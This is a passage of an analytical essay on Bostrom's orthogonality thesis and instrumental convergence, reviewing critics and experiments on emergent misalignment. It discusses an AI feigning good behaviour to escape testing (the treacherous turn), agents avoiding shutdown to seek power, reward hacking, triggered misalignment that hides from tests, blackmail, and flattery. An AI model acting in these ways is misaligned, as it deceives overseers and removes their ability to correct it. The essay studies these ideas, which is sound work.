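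The orthogonality thesis contributes much less to the argument than its fame suggests. It counters the hope that anything so intelligent must also be good, but it does not make a bad goal likely. Let *a* be the probability that the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, *b* the probability that it then has a goal that leaves no room for people, and *c* the probability that it then pursues this goal to the point of human extinction. The probability of extinction by this route is *a* × *b* × *c*. With invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.8 for *c*, the result is 0.4% if *b* is 0.01 and 28% if *b* is 0.7. The thesis is consistent with both values of *b*. It rebuts the claim that *b* must be zero because intelligence guarantees goodness, but any higher estimate of *b* has to come from the claim about default goals.

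Bostrom claims only "the outlines of an argument" for fearing that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and he says that the reasoning has "some loose ends". In particular, a project might prevent its machine from gaining a decisive advantage, or might give it goals that people could live with. He also concedes that it may seem incredible that anyone would release such a machine without strong grounds for trusting it, or that the rest of society would let them.

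His first reply is the treacherous turn. Suppose a machine is watched in a closed environment and released only if it behaves well. A machine with hostile goals would also behave well if it was clever enough to see that this was the way to get out, so good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals. In a note on page 283, Bostrom allows that behavioural tests could still have a supporting role, since misbehaviour would show that something was wrong, but he adds that "the converse does not hold". That is slightly too strong, because if misbehaviour in a test would raise the probability that a machine is dangerous, its absence must lower that probability at least a little. The reduction might be negligible for a machine that would certainly see through the test, but it could be substantial for one that might slip up.

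### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way the premises fit together. They reduce the argument to two premises. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. (They quote the older definition, with "freely vary", and attribute it to the book as well as the paper.)

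The premise about control requires general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes hard to explain. Programs already play the board game Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody, since they have no information about anything beyond the board.

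A Go program would become dangerous if it could think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the two thoughts seems arbitrary to them. They conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, but add that they may be wrong and that the risk deserves study.

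Häggström replies that the machine could have both thoughts. An agent can consider a statement without concluding that it is true, and more intelligence makes it less likely to accept a false one, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the Go machine should accept that "killing all humans has negative utility" depends on what "utility" means. If it means games won, and the killing makes no difference to that number, the statement is false. If it means the world's pleasure minus its suffering, the machine can agree that the killing would reduce it and carry on, because it cares only about Go. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental.

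Häggström has the better argument about ambiguity. In both premises, "intelligence" can mean great skill at prediction and planning in every field, including predicting what moral philosophers would say. A machine with that skill could outmanoeuvre people, and it is the kind of skill Bostrom had in mind. Müller and Cannon also overstate the thesis when they say it rules out any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. It requires only that some possible agents could reflect on their goals and keep them.

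The objection's remaining claim, that reflection would improve a machine's goals, raises the dispute about moral motivation again. Häggström also reports Armstrong's suggestion that the truth may lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. Perhaps a machine's goals would change over time and settle at one of a limited number of end points, some good for people and some not. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and would need to give the machine starting goals that lead to a good end point.

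Even if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both of the premises that Müller and Cannon discuss, those premises would show only that a catastrophe could happen. They include neither instrumental convergence nor the claim about default goals. Häggström puts the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10% and refers readers to a book for his reasons.

### Whether most goals lead to a search for power

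Recent critics have focused on instrumental convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Suppose a machine gives up its paperclip goal at noon. It serves the goal before noon and no longer has it afterward, so it never neglects the means to a goal it has. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called this a debate over words and said the machines to fear would want their goal the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. This seems right for predicting what a machine would do. At 11:59 the machine still judges the change by how many paperclips it would yield, so it has a motive to keep the goal, whether or not rationality requires it to.

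The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) challenges the inference from claims about which means are useful for an AI's goals to the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk. He considers two accounts of what it is to promote a goal and argues that accepting either one weakens the case for that conclusion.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap in Bostrom's wording of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom starts from the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals, and infers that many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of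 permanently disempowering humanity.

This is a good objection to instrumental convergence as a general claim about intelligent agents. It is less effective against chapter 8, where the machine's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, so it has no scruples to restrain it. So the premise about instrumental convergence also depends on the claim about default goals. If the first superintelligence had many values, as people do, we could not conclude from its need for resources that it would take them regardless of the harm.

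Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, in a simplified world of states and rewards, moving to states with more options tends to be the best policy for most ways of assigning the rewards. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so under most assignments the best policy is to avoid it. Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep for ever but never leave. By the theorem, most assignments would then make Dreamland a better choice than the rest of the world. He concludes that either designers could make an AI harmless by offering it Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or we can't predict much about what an agent will do by counting its options. He adds that an agent which values shutdown above everything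 else will shut itself down, even if most ways of reshuffling its values would have made it resist.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gets mixed results from a model of an agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. She is somewhat biased towards plans that begin by gaining more choices, because there are more such plans. She is also somewhat biased against them, because they leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which bias is stronger in general. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, he gives no better than even odds that Sia will make choices that promote her survival.

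Christian Tarsney reaches a more favourable verdict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result may be a set of probabilities for different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals, unbiased towards any outcome, is more likely to choose the wider option. Survival is usually the wider option, since a living agent can either do nothing, with much the same result as if it had died, or do something else.

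However, the result may not apply when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, for example, option A might let the agent rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, while option B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers A, which guarantees a good outcome, to B, which gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants just one of the four prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict the choice without some information about the agent's goals.

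The difficulty shrinks for an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because almost any goal would make that position attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about a machine with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one among many rivals. This supports the argument of chapter 8, which is about the first kind of machine, but makes it depend even more on first-mover advantage. Tarsney also does not defend the claim about default goals. He gives his agents random goals because he assumes ignorance of what they want, and he says that real AI agents might have values that predictably make them uninterested in power.

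## Whether the thesis predicts anything about the AI systems being built

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe depends heavily on which goals the first superintelligence is likely to have. The orthogonality thesis can't determine that, but many readers have treated it as a forecast.

### Three readings of one thesis

The essayist who complained about this habit was writing for fellow effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The essay distinguishes three claims that go by the same name. The weakest is that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of getting one, so caution is wise. The strongest is that we can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. This would make a friendly machine extremely unlikely, since only a tiny fraction of all possible goals leaves room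 for human beings.

According to the essayist, Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the weakest claim but word it in a way that leads readers to believe the stronger ones. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint", for example, could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that a highly intelligent machine is about equally likely to have any goal.

The essay gives three examples of people who seem to have read the thesis in the boldest way. In a paper on resilient foods, David Denkenberger and colleagues call a superintelligent machine's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that, in the scenario associated with *Superintelligence*, the machine's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why, without a specific reason,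 anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals.

The charge is fair against Denkenberger and colleagues. It is weaker against MacAskill, who was summarising a scenario, although his "almost certainly" is stronger than Bostrom's statement that the machine "may" have such a goal. The obvious answer to Miles's question is that developers adjust a machine until it behaves as they want, rather than drawing its goals at random. That may not justify confidence, but we cannot tell whether it does from the size of the space of possible goals.

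The essayist also ran two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. Both results are hard to interpret. Respondents to the 16-person poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom meant. In the 13-person poll, an early commenter called the claim of no statistical relationship clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. The essayist guesses that between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who know the thesis misread it. That range is so wide that the polls can have done little to narrow it.

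### What its defenders want it to do

Defenders reply that the weak claim is worth making because many people expect a clever enough machine to be good. Yudkowsky writes in his wiki article that if developers make a mistake while trying to build a nice AI, the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expand on this in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine birdlike aliens who evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, so that thirteen is correct and nine is not. The aliens are not making a factual mistake, and greater intelligence would not change what they care about. A visitor who doesn't care about the number of stones is not mistaken either. Similarly, a superintelligence that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes could predict exactly which jokes people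 will find funny, and "ace a written exam on ethics", without caring about humour or goodness.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the orthogonality thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with a particular objective. Any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They think the current method favours "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences, but they present this as an argument separate from the thesis.

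This is a good answer to the charge that they infer danger from the thesis alone. But they also say "orthogonal" means that intelligence and goals "vary separately", which a newcomer could easily take to mean that the two are statistically independent.

In his wiki article, Yudkowsky also describes what he calls the strong form of the thesis, which is easy to misread. In this form, the existence of an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. If planning how to count sand is easy, a mind that wants to count sand need not be any more complicated than one that does it for money. This is a claim about possible designs. It would be much less plausible as a claim about engineering, because developers who train a machine on examples may have plenty of examples of some goals and hardly any of others.

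### Training skill towards a chosen reward

Dung thinks current AI research gives some support to the thesis itself. Most advanced systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Developers specify the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. Dung argues that developers can train a system to excel at earning the reward under more or less any such rule.

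His best evidence is that systems that learn video games often find a way to collect points without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. This is a very effective way to score, though useless as a way of playing the game. Such systems are skilled at pursuing a goal that nobody would call sensible.

Dung concedes that the argument has limits, including that the reward must not come too rarely. Nobody knows whether almost any reward function could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems, which a superintelligence would need. If only some could, the need for this ability would indirectly limit what the machine might want. The argument may also fail for systems trained in other ways, and some philosophers deny that a system trained only to copy correct answers (supervised learning) has goals at all.

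The limit concerning breadth seems the most serious. A system that earned rewards only for counting sand would have little reason to learn chemistry or diplomacy. Developers give language models breadth mainly by first training them on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human values.

A reward also differs from a final goal. If engineers trained the litter robot by rewarding it for the weight of its bag, then on a dry beach with plenty of litter it would behave in much the same way whether it wanted a clean beach, a heavy bag or a high reward. Only an unusual situation, such as a patch of heavy wet sand, would reveal a difference. Dung avoids some of this difficulty by using a thin notion of a goal, on which to say that a system has a goal is to describe patterns in its behaviour. Bostrom's notion of a final goal is more demanding. The evidence from reinforcement learning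 is therefore stronger support for the claim that skill can serve almost any reward than for the claim that it can serve almost any final goal.

### Whether intelligence brings human values with it

Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's 2020 suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important facts may have a common root. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung points out that Railton's suggestion is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton does not say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. But it competes with Bostrom's claim about default goals, because it suggests that machines would normally acquire decent moral abilities as they became more intelligent.

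Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* and says that the thesis does not apply to language models. His main argument concerns the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what to consider when there are too many possibilities to consider them all. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could unfold in 30<sup>60</sup> ways, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could score every option, so a thinker needs a way to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen argues that values do this in animals by directing attention to food, danger and whatever else affects survival.

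In his account, language models solve the problem by learning from people. A model chooses each word partly by how plausibly it continues the text, and what is plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote the training material. He gives the example of a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. Even if the model knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, he says, the probability that it would suggest using people is zero, because nothing in its training would lead it to do so except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

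Heylighen is right that a thinker needs a filter, but the filter need not contain human morality. Relevance depends on the goal, so a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would benefit from a filter that picked out wire and factories. Chess programs have no moral values, yet they ignore most lines of play by estimating which positions are likely to win. The frame problem is a good objection to a machine that tries to calculate the consequences of everything, but the orthogonality thesis does not require such a machine.

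His description of language models is more persuasive as an account of what they do by default. He concedes that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he says developers need guardrails to prevent this. Such guardrails would be unnecessary if human values reliably filtered every step of a model's plans. Human writing also includes threats, frauds and the speeches of villains, and a model that learns to continue any text must learn to continue those too.

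Railton and Heylighen both give some reason to expect that a system with worse values would be less capable. Heylighen says that forcing a language model to maximise a single quantity would make it less creative and less intelligent. One way to investigate this is to change a model's apparent values and measure what else changes.

### Experiments that change a model's apparent values

Researchers have found that a language model fine-tuned (briefly trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice, may also begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment.

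Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on each of 13 datasets that induce the effect, making 104 combinations. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. Their 3,202 test items covered eight kinds of bad behaviour: abusive content, hostility to humanity, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, invented facts and flattery. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. A question about malware, for instance, would be a poor test of a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, because a bad answer might only reflect that training.

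Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 meant fully aligned. Coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. The control models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Since each control had the same prompts and training settings as its counterpart, the difference must come mainly from the answers the models learned to give. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed.

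The results are harder to interpret if a model has lost ability, because a model that has become worse at answering questions may give dangerous advice by mistake. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the usual scoring method does not distinguish such mistakes from misalignment. They therefore exclude lost capability from their definition of emergent misalignment and measure capability alongside behaviour. Counting only coherent answers also helps, but it isn't enough to refute Railton, because a model can write clearly and still have become worse at difficult problems.

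The experiment modestly supports the possibility claim. Researchers can train the same model on the same questions and produce a well-behaved or badly behaved version by changing the answers, so the starting model's intelligence did not determine the result. But these models are not superintelligent, and a critic could say that the two versions would become more alike as they became more intelligent.

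The results also give some reason to doubt that intelligence and values are unrelated in real systems. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a model that fitted the training examples at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one. In that task, at least, it was hard to teach the narrow lesson without also producing the broader bad behaviour.

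They also recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. From the activations that the test questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. The effects of the bad training therefore depended on what was already inside the models, including what they had learned before anyone trained them to follow instructions, so the training did not give them random new values.

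This evidence of a connection offers little reassurance, because the narrow training also produced bad behaviour. If values and abilities are linked in trained models, developers might get good values without aiming for them, but they might get bad ones the same way.

### What behaviour reveals about final goals

Domingues and colleagues describe several competing explanations for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous character that the model had already learned to imitate. The model may instead be responding to the intentions that the training examples seem to imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. These explanations fit much the same behaviour but suggest different answers about what final goal, if any, the model has, so bad behaviour alone does not show that a model has acquired the final goal of doing harm.

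Good behaviour is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Some attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hide it, leaving models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when a particular context triggers them. If the trigger appeared in one prompt in 10,000 (an invented figure), a test of 3,202 randomly chosen prompts would miss it about 73% of the time (0.9999<sup>3202</sup> ≈ 0.73). The model could then pass without deceiving anyone, unlike the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the test did not include the trigger.

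People who study AI still disagree about how much to infer from an AI's good behaviour. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. One of their main disagreements was about how well future AIs, far more numerous and capable than people, would treat us, and how relevant it is that current AIs seem "pretty nice". Current AIs' niceness is evidence about what present training methods produce in ordinary use, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that no longer needs anyone's approval, because nobody has been able to observe one.

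### Simple goals and human text

Bostrom expected a simple goal because values such as human flourishing are hard to write in code. Developers of language models do not have to write them. They train a model to predict human text, and then reward answers that people like. A model trained this way has already learned a good deal about what people mean by "flourishing", so the difficulty of defining it in code is no longer a good reason to expect a simpler goal.

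But a model can understand a value without caring about it, a distinction Bostrom made in 2003. Rewarding answers that people like may also teach a model to seek people's approval instead of their welfare. Heylighen thinks commercial pressure favors submissive, flattering AI, and he warns that chatbots have encouraged delusions in vulnerable users. He considers this a much more realistic danger than a machine that wants to dominate people, a desire he attributes to natural selection.

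Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that simple goals are the likely result, but they are far more pessimistic than Heylighen. They expect gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training, to produce strange goals that nobody intended. Emergent misalignment partly fits their expectation, since a developer who only wanted a model to write certain code could end up with one that is hostile to humanity. But the bad behaviour found so far is recognisably human. This may be partly because researchers look for familiar faults such as deception and flattery. A test for eight such faults would probably miss a weak interest in something unrelated to them, such as sand.

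Training AI systems on human text therefore weakens Bostrom's reason for expecting a simple goal much more than it weakens the worry that the goal could be bad.

### Bostrom's recent statements

Bostrom has continued to treat alignment as an unsolved problem. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports on an interview Bostrom gave to *The London Standard*. He said he was impressed by how fast AI had recently progressed and thought the world was on track towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people. Asked whether he still considered AI a bigger threat than climate change, he replied that civilisation might destroy itself in some other way before people could "try our luck with superintelligence".

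Bostrom named four challenges: aligning AI with human values, governing how people use it, respecting the moral status that some digital minds may have, and making sure that our superintelligence gets along with any others that may exist, such as those of alien civilisations. Al-Sibai reports no comment from him on the orthogonality thesis, or on whether training on human text makes a machine's goals more human.

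According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of Bostrom's 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he distinguishes getting an AI to do what its creators intend from deciding whose values should guide it. The first task is close to the value-loading problem. The summary also reports that he thinks a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, though he doubts that competition between companies and countries would allow one. Such a pause would be useful only if developers could use the time to influence the machine's goals.
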